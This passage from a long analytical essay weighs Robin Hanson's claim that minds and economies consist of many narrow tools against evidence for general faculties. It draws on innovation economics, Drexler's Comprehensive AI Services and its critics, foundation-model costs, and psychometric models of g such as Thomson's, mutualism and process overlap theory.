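The real samples fall between the two imaginary minds from the last section. A tail index of 1.5, the case that suits Hanson, gives the top tenth 46 per cent of the value, which is close to the German figure. An index of 0.5 gives the top tenth almost all of it. Scherer and Harhoff's range of 48 to 93 per cent covers most of the gap between these two cases. Small samples tend to miss the rarest and largest successes, so the true distributions may be more unequal than the measured ones.

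All of these measurements are less reliable for the largest values. Pakes estimated the value of patents from renewal fees. An owner who pays a fee of 1,000 francs shows that the patent is worth at least that much, but the owner of a patent worth 50 million francs pays the same fee. The estimates of the largest values therefore depend partly on the shape of the curve that Pakes assumed.

A newer method estimates a patent's value from how the stock market reacts to it. Leonid Kogan and three colleagues published it in 2017, and many economists have used it since. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) re-examine what it measures in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*. Share prices move for many reasons, so the method can only estimate the average value of patents that produce a similar price movement. If one patent is worth nothing, another is worth 100, and the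 market reacts the same way to both, each gets an estimate of 50. These estimates always vary less than the real values, so researchers who take them at face value will underestimate how much patents differ in value.

Samples of patents, drugs and start-ups are also biased against Hanson's view, because they leave out nearly all the small improvements people make in their everyday work. A mechanic who finds a better way to grease an axle doesn't usually patent it or start a company, and neither does an accounts clerk who finds a quicker way to close the books. We can't use these samples to measure what such improvements are worth. If there are enough of them, they could supply most of the total value, and the smooth locomotive graph is some evidence that they matter.

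Scherer and Harhoff conclude that returns are so unequal that investors can't remove most of the uncertainty even by backing many projects, because the result still depends on whether one of the rare big successes is among them. Averaging still helps, but much less than it would if the projects had similar returns. This fits poorly with Hanson's comparison between products and nations, since he expects luck to average out in anything as broad as a nation.

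*New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025), the most recent of these studies, bears on both of Hanson's questions. It examines co-invention, the further inventing that people do to put a new technology to use. Incremental co-invention is spread widely over regions, industries and firms. Novel co-invention is difficult and rarely succeeds, but its successes create most of the total value, so the value stays concentrated in a few places and firms. This goes against the idea that most value comes from small innovations. But the valuable innovations aren't necessarily general, because people co-invent to fit a technology to a particular use.

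### General-purpose technologies

The best candidates for valuable general tools are what economists call general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s for technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make invention more worthwhile in those industries. Steam power and electricity are standard examples.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same three tests and illustrate them by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo. Light bulbs made almost every workplace safer and more productive, but they stopped raising productivity once every workplace had them. The dynamo turned mechanical energy into electricity that wires could carry to motors elsewhere. Factories had been driving their machines with belts from a central engine. Electric motors saved energy in all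 but the simplest layouts and let owners put machines wherever the work needed them, so people invented new kinds of factory. The dynamo kept raising productivity because each of these inventions started its own round of adoption.

Baily and colleagues list sixteen general-purpose technologies from the last 11,000 years, from farming and writing to the computer and the internet. The list is probably incomplete, but if only a few dozen have ever existed, Hanson is right that most tools are specific. The open question is how much of the value comes from the few general ones.

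They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The evidence is better for some of the three tests than for others. On improvement, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. On further invention, they point to new products, production methods and ways of organising companies. Estimates of adoption varied with whom the surveys asked. About 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2025 that they had recently used AI of any kind to produce goods or services. In a McKinsey survey from early 2024, 72 per cent of respondents, mostly from large corporations, said their company used AI in at least one part of the business. In a third survey, 40 per cent of American workers had used generative AI themselves.

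Baily and colleagues' three tests measure how far a technology's effects can spread and how long they may last, not its share of all value, so a technology can pass all three without yet being worth much. In another McKinsey survey they cite, 80 per cent of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's overall earnings. Baily and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether generative AI will raise productivity growth across the economy.

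General-purpose technologies are also a poor analogy for a general faculty. Every industry uses electricity, but electricity only moves energy, and people still have to work out how to rearrange a factory. Similarly, a brain could contain a timer that nearly every skill relies on, and the timer would be very valuable but still have only one limited job. Evidence that some widely used tools are extremely valuable therefore counts against Hanson's claim about value, but not against the claim that minds consist of tools.

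### Dividing the credit

Comparing the value of general and specific tools requires first deciding how to divide what they produce together. Suppose a dynamo is worth 10 to a factory with the old layout. A new layout is worth nothing without the dynamo, but the two together are worth 100. Removing the dynamo would cost the factory 100, and removing the new layout would cost it 90. These losses add up to 190, more than the 100 that the two are worth together.

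The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to avoid counting the same value twice. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. The dynamo adds 10 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so it gets 55. The layout adds nothing if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so it gets 45.

If 100 industries each invent their own way of using the dynamo, and each invention adds 90, the total is 9,010. The dynamo's share is 4,510 and each invention gets 45. A believer in general tools can say that the dynamo is worth a hundred times as much as anything else in this economy, while Hanson can say of the same economy that almost half of the value is in lots of little things.

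The division of credit also depends on what people would have used instead. If steam engines and belts could have supplied 80 of each 90, the dynamo deserves credit only for the other 10. It also depends on whether we measure value by price. People pay for electricity by the unit, at a price that may be close to what it costs to supply, and they pay nothing for arithmetic. Measuring value by revenue would therefore assign most of the credit to the specific products that use electricity and arithmetic.

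Hanson's example of schooling has this problem. Reading is only one of the thousands of things a pupil learns, but the pupil learns much of the chemistry, the history and later the rules of a trade by reading. Reading is therefore worth more than almost everything else the pupil learns if we judge each item by what the pupil would lose without it, but it is worth little if we judge by what employers pay extra for, because nearly every applicant can read.

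His example of nations has a related flaw. Hanson looks at the advantages that some nations have over others, and nations can't have an advantage in something they all share. Two bakeries on the same street both have electricity, so electricity can't explain why one makes more money. Its sourdough recipe might, even though both bakeries would close within a week without power. In the same way, the differences between two adults might consist of thousands of specific skills, while both adults depend on some ability that every healthy adult has.

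This means that the pattern Hanson sees in schools, firms and nations would appear whether or not general tools hold most of the value, so it is weak evidence about minds. A better test would compare a general tool with a specific one that does the same job. AI makes such comparisons possible, at least in principle.

### AI as a collection of services

In a 2019 interview, Hanson described his research on how automated American jobs were, which used ratings of about 800 kinds of job collected over 20 years. About 25 variables, most of them mundane, predicted half of the variation in automation. These predictors hardly changed over the period, and when a job became more automated, its employment and wages barely changed. Most of this automation came from machines built to do one thing a person used to do, not from AI research. This fits the tools view well, but the data come from before anyone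 could buy a general AI system.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could keep this form. He calls his proposal Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft part, with limited time and resources. Each service may become far better than any person at its task, and together they may cover everything people want done. One of the services is developing new services.

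Drexler assumes that no single service will need every ability AI can have, but that people will always want new services, so there has to be some general way of adding abilities. He therefore proposes a general development process, similar to a general learner, that produces narrow tools.

Drexler's argument for splitting up tasks starts from how people organise difficult work. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These fields depend very little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time. Merging the daily work of a chemist and an accountant would gain almost nothing. Someone has to coordinate them, but that person needs only a small part of what each of them knows. Drexler argues that a single system built to do all four jobs would contain the same divisions, but they would be harder to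 see.

But the company in this example consists of people, so it is weaker evidence for bounded services than it first appears. The chemist could have trained as an accountant. Division of labour among people shows that specialised knowledge is useful, but such knowledge is just as useful to general learners who have each studied something different.

Drexler cites a 2017 Google translation system as evidence from AI. It had thousands of small networks, all built the same way, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had designed them to. This structure let engineers make the model about 1,000 times larger without much loss of efficiency. So specialisation is useful even within what looks like one task. But a single training process produced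 all of the specialists, and customers got one product, so the example doesn't show that anyone will want to sell the parts separately.

Drexler also explains how a collection of services could act like one general system. He suggests representing tasks the way deep learning systems commonly represent other things, as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with similar ones close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and a broader service covers a larger region. For each request, the system finds the nearest service. If no service covers the request, a development service builds one, which takes longer and uses more data and computing. The search is practical, since one method he cites finds the hundred nearest neighbours among ten million points in a few thousandths of a second, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

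A service with a bounded task may still need broad knowledge. Someone who translates novels, contracts and football reports has to know something about people, law and football, and Drexler expects the same of a machine. He describes an early comparison between specialised and general systems, in which Google trained one model to translate 12 language pairs. The model used no more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than a model for a single pair, a large saving over 12 separate models, and its accuracy came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Later multilingual models did better than the earlier specialised ones.

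"Narrow" can therefore describe what a tool does or what it knows. A translation service does one thing, but it works better when it knows about everything. Drexler's scheme only needs tools to be narrow in what they do, while Hanson's claim that knowledge comes in many separately valuable pieces is closer to the second meaning.

### Make or buy?

Hanson welcomed the report in a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, and pointed out that it concerns a different kind of lumpiness. He had asked how much of all progress comes in one innovation, while Drexler's scheme depends on how many tasks it makes sense to give to one system. If one system handles a huge range of tasks because splitting them would be inefficient, it is a lump in this second sense, even if people developed it gradually.

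Economists have long studied a similar question about firms, called "make or buy". A firm gets bigger when it makes something itself instead of buying it. According to Hanson, this tends to be worthwhile when the thing needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract for it is hard to write. A bakery, for example, mixes its own dough because the baker adjusts it to the oven and the weather all morning, but it buys flour because "500 kilos of this grade on Tuesday" is easy to put in a contract. Without such a reason, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up under one monopolist, and Hanson thinks people who expect one AI to do everything are repeating their mistake.

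The comparison with firms is useful for thinking about which tasks belong together. But some of the limits on firms come from how people behave. Suppliers cheat, employees slack off, and managers don't hear about problems until too late. The components of one AI system don't have separate financial interests, so it's not obvious how much of this carries over. The size of a firm is also distinct from the breadth of a product, since one company could own a thousand narrow services and many companies could rent the same general model. So the economics of firms may be more useful for predicting who will own AI systems than how general those systems will be.

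### The case for unified systems

*How Lumpy AI Services?* also quotes three critics of the report. Peter McCluskey was only mildly persuaded. He wrote that splitting software into modules normally makes it easier to develop, but that this seems to matter less in machine learning. The example of curing cancer also bothered him, because dividing the research into pieces small enough for people to check may delay the cure by hours or months compared with using a single system.

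Rohin Shah based his objection on the record of deep learning. In computer vision and language, researchers had repeatedly done better by training one network "end to end", from the raw input to the final output, than by designing separate stages. Shah thought services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing. He expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

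The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the most detailed reply, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything, but he had doubts about what would come after that. He noted that people are the only example of general intelligence so far and that each person is a single agent with open-ended goals, so he expected general AI to be similar. He also argued that many complex tasks don't split easily into separate parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and a lot of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to give the understanding to one service and the writing to another.

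Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If a thousand services all need to understand language, plan ahead and judge what a customer wants, it may be cheaper to build one system with these abilities than to build them into each service. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would save the cost of retraining, and it would resemble the general AI that Drexler said was unnecessary. Even if the services stay separate, something has to choose and combine them for each new job, and doing that well may take a broad understanding of the world.

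Ngo is saying that most mental work is hard to hand to a separate service because it depends on so much context. This is probably true of some jobs and not others. Converting an invoice into another currency needs only a number, a date and two currency codes, so any service can do it. Advising a company on whether to sue a supplier needs the contract, the history of the relationship, the state of the company's finances and some idea of what its director is really angry about. A lawyer could write all of this down for a separate service, but deciding what to include is much of the work.

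Hanson replies that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much larger scope will need more. He thinks it is a beginner's mistake to underestimate how hard it is to build large software without structure. This doesn't answer Ngo, who allows that a general AI may be modular. Ngo denies that people will do best by choosing the modules and requiring the connections between them to be understandable to people. A training process may find better divisions, as it did in Google's translation system, and they may not correspond to anything a customer would want to buy.

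### Models that companies train once and adapt

Critics who returned to Drexler's report some years later had a different complaint, that it said too little about foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model once on very broad data, then adapts it to particular tasks through fine-tuning, which takes far less data and computing than the original training. Automation spreads slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive if every task needs its own model, trained from scratch, but it may spread much faster if developers can share most of the cost among all tasks.

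Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a model built from scratch for one task costs $10 million, while a foundation model costs $1 billion plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task. Automating 1,000 tasks would then cost $10 billion with separate models and $1.1 billion with the foundation model. The foundation model would be far too expensive for a single task, but it becomes cheaper after just over 100. It also makes new tasks worth automating, because a job worth $1 million in total would justify spending $100,000 to adapt an existing model but not $10 million to build a new one.

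If Hanson is right that most of the value in the economy comes from a huge number of little tasks, many of those tasks would be too small to justify the cost of building a separate tool. A general model could do them anyway, so the case for a general tool might get stronger as the value gets more scattered.

Specialised models can still be cheaper to run. If a general model costs one cent per use and a small specialised one costs a tenth of a cent, a specialised model that costs $90,000 to make recovers that cost after 10 million uses. A bank that checks 10 million payments a week would get there in a week and should have one, while a parish council that writes 40 letters a year should use the general model. On these assumptions, specialised tools do the most common work and general tools do the rare work, though the specialised tools may themselves be cut-down versions of the general one.

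The complaint about foundation models applies more to what Drexler emphasized than to his principle. He mentioned that a service close to a new task could be a starting point for fine-tuning, and his chapter on translation describes models with broad knowledge doing bounded work. A company can sell a bounded service built on a foundation model without breaking any of his rules. But services built on the same model share most of their abilities, and improving that model can improve all of them together, so the economy would have many narrow products but very few independent tools.

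The saving also depends on how much of the cost of automating a task goes into the model. Suppose that $9 million of the original $10 million per task went on cleaning up data, connecting the model to other software, training staff and checking for dangerous mistakes. A foundation model doesn't remove any of those costs. Automating 1,000 tasks would then cost $10.1 billion with a foundation model, slightly more than the $10 billion it would have cost with every model built from scratch. Whether general models have displaced specialised ones therefore depends partly on how much of this other work each task requires.

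### Specialised and general products in use

By 2025 developers routinely combined general models with narrow tools. Baily and colleagues describe a standard process in which a developer trains a foundation model, then fine-tunes it for an application. They report that as the cost of improving foundation models rose, researchers put more effort into fine-tuning. Developers had also built small models, such as Microsoft's Phi, that performed well for their size and could run on personal devices.

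Many of the specialised products in their survey contain a general model. OpenAI lets customers make versions of ChatGPT for particular fields, such as law. GitHub Copilot puts a language model into the software that programmers already use. Researchers have built a generative model that works with the standard format for exchanging hospital records, and others have designed an interface to help control-room staff balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Copilot's price covers both a general model and the work of fitting it into an editor, so it doesn't show how much of the value comes from each, just as it was hard to separate the value of the dynamo from that of the factory layout.

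The field studies that Baily and colleagues cite show that such products can help. Call-centre staff became 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers with Copilot finished a task 56 per cent faster, though GitHub staff helped write the Copilot study, so it needs some caution. But the five studies in Baily and colleagues' table measured only what changes when people have an AI tool. None compared a specialised product with a general one, so they don't show whether a narrower tool would have done better, worse or equally well for a tenth of the price.

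Radiology gives a less direct comparison. About 30 per cent of American radiologists were using AI in 2020, before chatbots became popular. According to Baily and colleagues, generative AI then spread AI to every stage of the work, including insurance approvals, tracking patients and writing reports. Hospitals might never have bought separate tools for these small surrounding tasks. However, one study they cite found that radiologists often can't tell how far to trust an AI's reading of an image, so the two together can perform disappointingly. Another concluded that hospitals often can't justify adopting AI on financial grounds alone.

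Deploying AI still seems to take a lot of task-specific work. Baily and colleagues say that companies have to retool, retrain and reorganise to get much out of a new technology, and they cite Bresnahan's observation that earlier kinds of AI spread first where this was least necessary. Those were mostly companies such as Amazon that had run on software from the start, and Baily and colleagues expect the same companies to lead with generative AI. But about 1 to 4 per cent of American job advertisements mentioned AI skills, depending on how broadly one counts, and the share had risen only modestly since 2017. So most employers weren't looking for specialists to adapt AI to their business. They may have found that the general product needed little adapting, or they may not yet have tried it on anything difficult.

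## Are human mental abilities one faculty or many?

Hanson drew most of his evidence that intelligence is many narrow tools from firms, jobs and schools, but psychologists have tested mental abilities directly for more than a century. Their best-known finding, which seems to contradict Hanson, is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common.

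The British psychologist Charles Spearman based a theory on this pattern. His 1904 paper on "general intelligence" describes experiments on 123 people. He tested the 24 oldest children of a village school to find the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each could detect. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he compared similar measurements with the boys' places in examinations. Spearman concluded that a single general factor was common to all these abilities. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have since found positive correlations between mental tests in many cultures and populations.

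The g factor is a single number per person that summarises these correlations. In Spearman's model, a person's score on test *i* is λᵢ × *g* + *s*ᵢ, where the loading λᵢ is how strongly the test reflects *g* and *s*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary, number series and memory for digits have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, vocabulary would correlate at 0.56 with number series and 0.40 with memory for digits, and the latter two would correlate at 0.35.

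Researchers use factor analysis to work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For these three tests, 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 is 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 gives the vocabulary test a loading of 0.8. The square of a loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in that test's scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 25 per cent, which average 46 per cent.

The general factor, *g*, usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores on a battery of mental tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). One factor isn't enough to fit real test batteries, so most modern models place *g* above several group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. These group factors explain why some tests correlate more closely with each other than *g* alone would predict.

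The share of variance that one factor describes also depends on which tests psychologists keep. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi made up five tests with random positive correlations and found that one factor described 56 per cent of the variance. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68 per cent. He suspects something similar happens in practice, because psychologists validate new intelligence tests by checking that they correlate with old ones.

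A factor also doesn't have to correspond to a part of the mind. Shalizi's students analyse data on cars, and the main factor is size. Big cars tend to have more seats, more weight and more horsepower, but size isn't a component of the car. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, using thermometers and economic indexes. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, while an economic index only summarises what companies are doing. We can't tell from the correlations between mental tests which of these *g* resembles.

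They also concern only differences between people, so, like Hanson's comparison of nations, they can't reveal a faculty that everyone shares equally. And even if people had thousands of separate tools, differences in how well their brain cells worked could alone produce a large *g*.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman thought he could use the pattern of correlations between tests to prove that a general factor existed. If one factor accounts for them all, then for any four tests *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ equals *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃, because each side is the product of the same four loadings. Real correlations came close to satisfying this equation.

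In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that dice could come close to it too. He invented ten "tests" whose scores were totals of dice. Of his 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards several, but never more than five. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five of them, which gives a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244.

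Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's check was supposed to give about 1 when a general factor was present, and it gave 1.04 for the dice, which had no general factor. Thomson calculated that he would need more than a thousand boys even to begin to distinguish his dice from a set that had one.

Thomson had chosen the overlaps carefully to get this result, and Spearman complained that it was prearranged. But random overlaps work even better. Suppose the mind has *N* independent elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and people differ equally in each. One test draws on a random fraction *p*₁ of them and another on a random fraction *p*₂. They use *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N* elements, and on average they share *p*₁*p*₂*N*. If scores are sums of elements, each test's variance is proportional to the number it uses, and the covariance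 is proportional to the number they share. The correlation is therefore

*r* = *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

With 10,000 elements and fractions of 0.64 and 0.25, the tests use 6,400 and 2,500 elements and share about 1,600. The correlation is 1,600 / 4,000, or 0.4.

Spearman's model gives exactly this correlation for loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.25. The same holds for every other pair of tests, so when *N* is large, one factor fits the table of correlations perfectly. A psychologist who saw only the scores would report a strong *g*, even though 10,000 unrelated causes had produced it.

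Shalizi tried a version of this with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. One factor described 47.8 per cent of the variance, and the data easily passed a standard check for having only one factor. That share was higher than usual, as the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29 per cent. He also admits that the simulated data fit a single factor too well. Real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check, so the mind must have at least a little more structure than the model.

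Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones, and a century of better statistics has done little to change that. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that a modern version of Thomson's model was statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

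Shalizi has suggested looking beyond correlations. In his notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, last updated July 2025), he notes that if a single factor determines people's scores on 11 tests, apart from noise, then their noise-free scores must lie along a line in 11-dimensional space. Thomson's model has no such restriction. But Spearman allowed each test its own lasting specific ability, which would also scatter people away from the line. Checking for the line might therefore rule out only a one-factor theory without specific abilities, which hardly anyone holds.

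### Is Thomson's model just g in pieces?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson divided Spearman's general ability, *g*, into thousands of pieces but never got rid of it. On this reading, each bond is a small piece of general ability because it can help with any test, and the fraction of bonds that a test draws on is the same as Spearman's loading.

This seems right as a point about statistics. The two models predict the same correlations because they are nearly the same equation. But even though every piece is general in Tredoux's sense, progress still depends on whether one discovery could improve all the pieces or each needs a separate one.

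Tredoux's stronger objection to the model as a picture of thinking is that Thomson's bonds just add up, so more bonds always means a higher score. Hard problems usually have steps that depend on one another, and something has to divide up the work, put the steps in order and combine the results. Thomson's model leaves out whatever does this, which could be a real source of *g* if it also varies between people.

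Hanson uses the same mathematics in his 2014 reply to Bostrom, where he says that a common *g* factor would exist even if the brain's modules varied independently. This is true only if tasks share many modules. In Thomson's model, *g* accounts for a fraction *p* of a test's variance, where *p* is the share of all the varying modules that the test uses. For *g* to explain 40 to 60 per cent, the average test has to use about half of them. In the imaginary economy with 10,000 tools and 20 per job, *p* is 0.002, so performance on any two jobs would correlate at 0.002, which is too weak for Spearman to have detected.

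The tools a task uses don't have to be a random selection, though. Suppose each test uses ten tools from a common set of 12, plus ten specialised tools that no other test uses. Two tests then share 8.3 of their 20 tools on average and correlate at about 0.42. With enough tests, none of the 12 common tools will be used in every test, and the mind can also have any number of specialised tools.

The correlations are therefore compatible with the tools view, but they limit what the tools could be like. If each task draws on half of 10,000 tools, improving one tool helps half of all tasks by an amount too small to notice. If nearly every task uses the same 12 tools, improving one of them helps most tasks quite a lot, which is close to a general improvement even though the mind has many tools.

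### Abilities that help one another grow

Tests might also correlate because abilities help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from a lesson on fractions, and a child who reasons well can work out what unfamiliar words mean. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea into the mutualism model, borrowing an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit from one another:

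d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, and *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows. *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on the child's genes and environment. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

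Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic have links of 0.2 in each direction. A child whose limits are both 100 ends up at 125 in both. Another child, with a vocabulary limit of 120 and the same arithmetic limit, reaches about 146 in vocabulary and about 129 in arithmetic. The second child is better at arithmetic only because of a better vocabulary. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and independently, the abilities correlate at about 0.38.

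The links can be weaker if there are more of them. Ten abilities with links of only 0.07 between every pair have correlations of about 0.42. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that this matters because transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones. They also show that a mutualism model with equal links implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as one general factor with equal loadings.

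Mutualism is a version of the tools view with feedback between abilities, and it resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. In the example with ten abilities, raising every limit by 1 leads to a further gain of 0.63 in each ability, then 0.40, and so on, for a total of 2.7. If the links were one ninth or stronger, the gains would never die away. People's abilities level off, so if the model is right, their links are too weak to keep the gains going. We can't infer from this how strong the links would be in a machine that could redesign itself.

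Young children are the obvious test of mutualism, since their abilities haven't had long to help each other. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable by age three, when the model should predict weaker correlations between abilities. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise about the model's predictions was wrong. They also complained that after a hundred years psychologists still don't agree on what *g* is or how it works in the brain.

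### Attention as a bottleneck

Thomson never said what his bonds were. In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fill this gap with process overlap theory. They divide mental processes into specific ones, such as verbal and spatial processes, and executive ones, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Most test questions need some executive processes as well as specific ones, but no single process is necessary for every question. In this theory, the g factor is a summary of the overlap, like an economic index.

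The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Within one domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains it can't, so a person has to pass each domain's part of the question separately. The chance of a right answer is the product

*P* = Π *e*^*z* / (1 + *e*^*z*)

with one term for each domain. In each term, *z* adds up how far the person's abilities in that domain exceed the question's difficulty.

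Suppose someone must pass both the executive and spatial parts of a puzzle to solve it, and has a 90 per cent chance of passing the first and a 50 per cent chance of passing the second. Their chance of solving the puzzle is 45 per cent, and training that raised their chance on the spatial part to 90 per cent would increase it to 81 per cent. Someone with only a 30 per cent chance on the executive part can't do better than 30 per cent overall, however good their spatial ability. They would have the same trouble with verbal and numerical puzzles that made similar demands on attention.

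On this view, people have several tools for controlling attention, and almost every task depends on them. Improving them would raise performance in many fields, while improving a spatial tool would help only with spatial tasks. The view also explains why group factors exist, which Thomson's original model doesn't.

Process overlap theory is weakest in its account of executive processes. Conway and colleagues concede that the 2016 theory left these processes unexplained, because researchers on attention disagree about what they are. Randall Engle's group regards control of attention as one broad ability, while Akira Miyake's group favors three separate functions. If Engle's group is right, process overlap theory begins to look like a theory of one general faculty, control of attention.

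### The case for specialised modules

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby defended a stronger version of the tools view. They argued that natural selection favors solving specific problems, such as avoiding poisonous food, choosing a mate and noticing when somebody cheats, rather than solving problems in general. They also argued that a program designed for one of these can be faster and more reliable than one that has to work on all of them.

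Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. When the rule is about who may take a benefit, and each card shows whether a person took it on one side and whether they met the condition on the other, most people correctly choose the cards that could reveal a cheat. Cosmides concluded that people have a program for detecting cheats that doesn't work on logic puzzles in general.

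People may instead be solving the puzzle with general abilities to understand language, which some versions engage better than others. In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto changed the story so that the right cards seemed relevant, and many more people solved the puzzle, even with rules that had nothing to do with cheating.

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argues that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". Brains are tiny compared with the world, so a useful program has to take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for faces will fail for falling rocks. Evolution therefore bundled together many specialized programs, or "idiot savants", so that each can handle some problems that others can't. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover.

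This law is compatible with the g factor, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others, though the two seem to conflict. A family that spends more on its house has less left for its car, yet families with expensive houses usually have expensive cars too, because some families are richer. Similarly, each brain may face trade-offs between its programs while some brains work better than others.

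The law is also consistent with a general learner that uses different shortcuts in different fields. Tooby's argument shows that the finished skills must be specialised, but not that evolution had to supply each one.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did more than anyone to get modules taken seriously, thought this theory went much too far. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that perception is modular because it ignores most of what we know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. But when we decide what to believe, almost anything we know might be relevant. If a colleague is late for work, the reason might be a rail strike, a new baby or last night's football. Fodor didn't see how a module with access to only one kind of information could make that judgement.

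Fodor later argued that something has to choose the right module for each problem, the same difficulty Ngo saw in Drexler's services. The cheat detector can't start until something recognises that a situation involves a deal between people. Tooby accepts that the mind has to solve this problem. He says its architecture must determine when each program, or combination of programs, does more good than harm, and must translate between the formats they use. He knows that this sometimes fails, because he once got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, terrified of falling but needing to keep climbing.

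Drexler's proposed system would route each request to the nearest service without being able to do the work itself. That is probably enough when problems resemble earlier ones, but it is less convincing for Fodor's examples, where the difficulty is identifying the kind of problem.

Evolution can't have prepared people for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people couldn't read. Yet in people who learn to read, a small region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere specialises in written words, and damage there can leave someone able to write a sentence but unable to read it back. Literate adults therefore have at least one specialised mental tool that they weren't born with. A general ability to learn should produce such tools, though learning to read also relies on older ones, including vision and spoken language.

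### Training, schooling, jobs and brain damage

Correlations can't settle the matter, so a better approach is to change one ability and see what happens to the others. In Thomson's model, two tests that each draw on half of the mind's elements share half of the elements they use. The model therefore predicts that training that improves every element in one test equally will improve performance on the other by half as much.

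Training on particular mental tasks does not produce broad gains in ability. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 11,430 people did brain-training exercises online for six weeks. They got better at the exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved on similar memory tasks but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic over control groups that had done some other activity.

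These results count most clearly against the idea that shared abilities are easy to improve, and against strong, fast links between abilities in the mutualism model. They don't prove that no general faculty exists, because practice may only teach tricks for one task, such as grouping digits into dates, and leave the faculty unchanged. The same could be true of Thomson's shared elements. Mutualism's links could also still exist if they work slowly over a whole childhood.

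Schooling lasts much longer than any training course and has larger effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the method. Some studies compared people who had similar scores before going on to different amounts of schooling. Others used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off for starting school.

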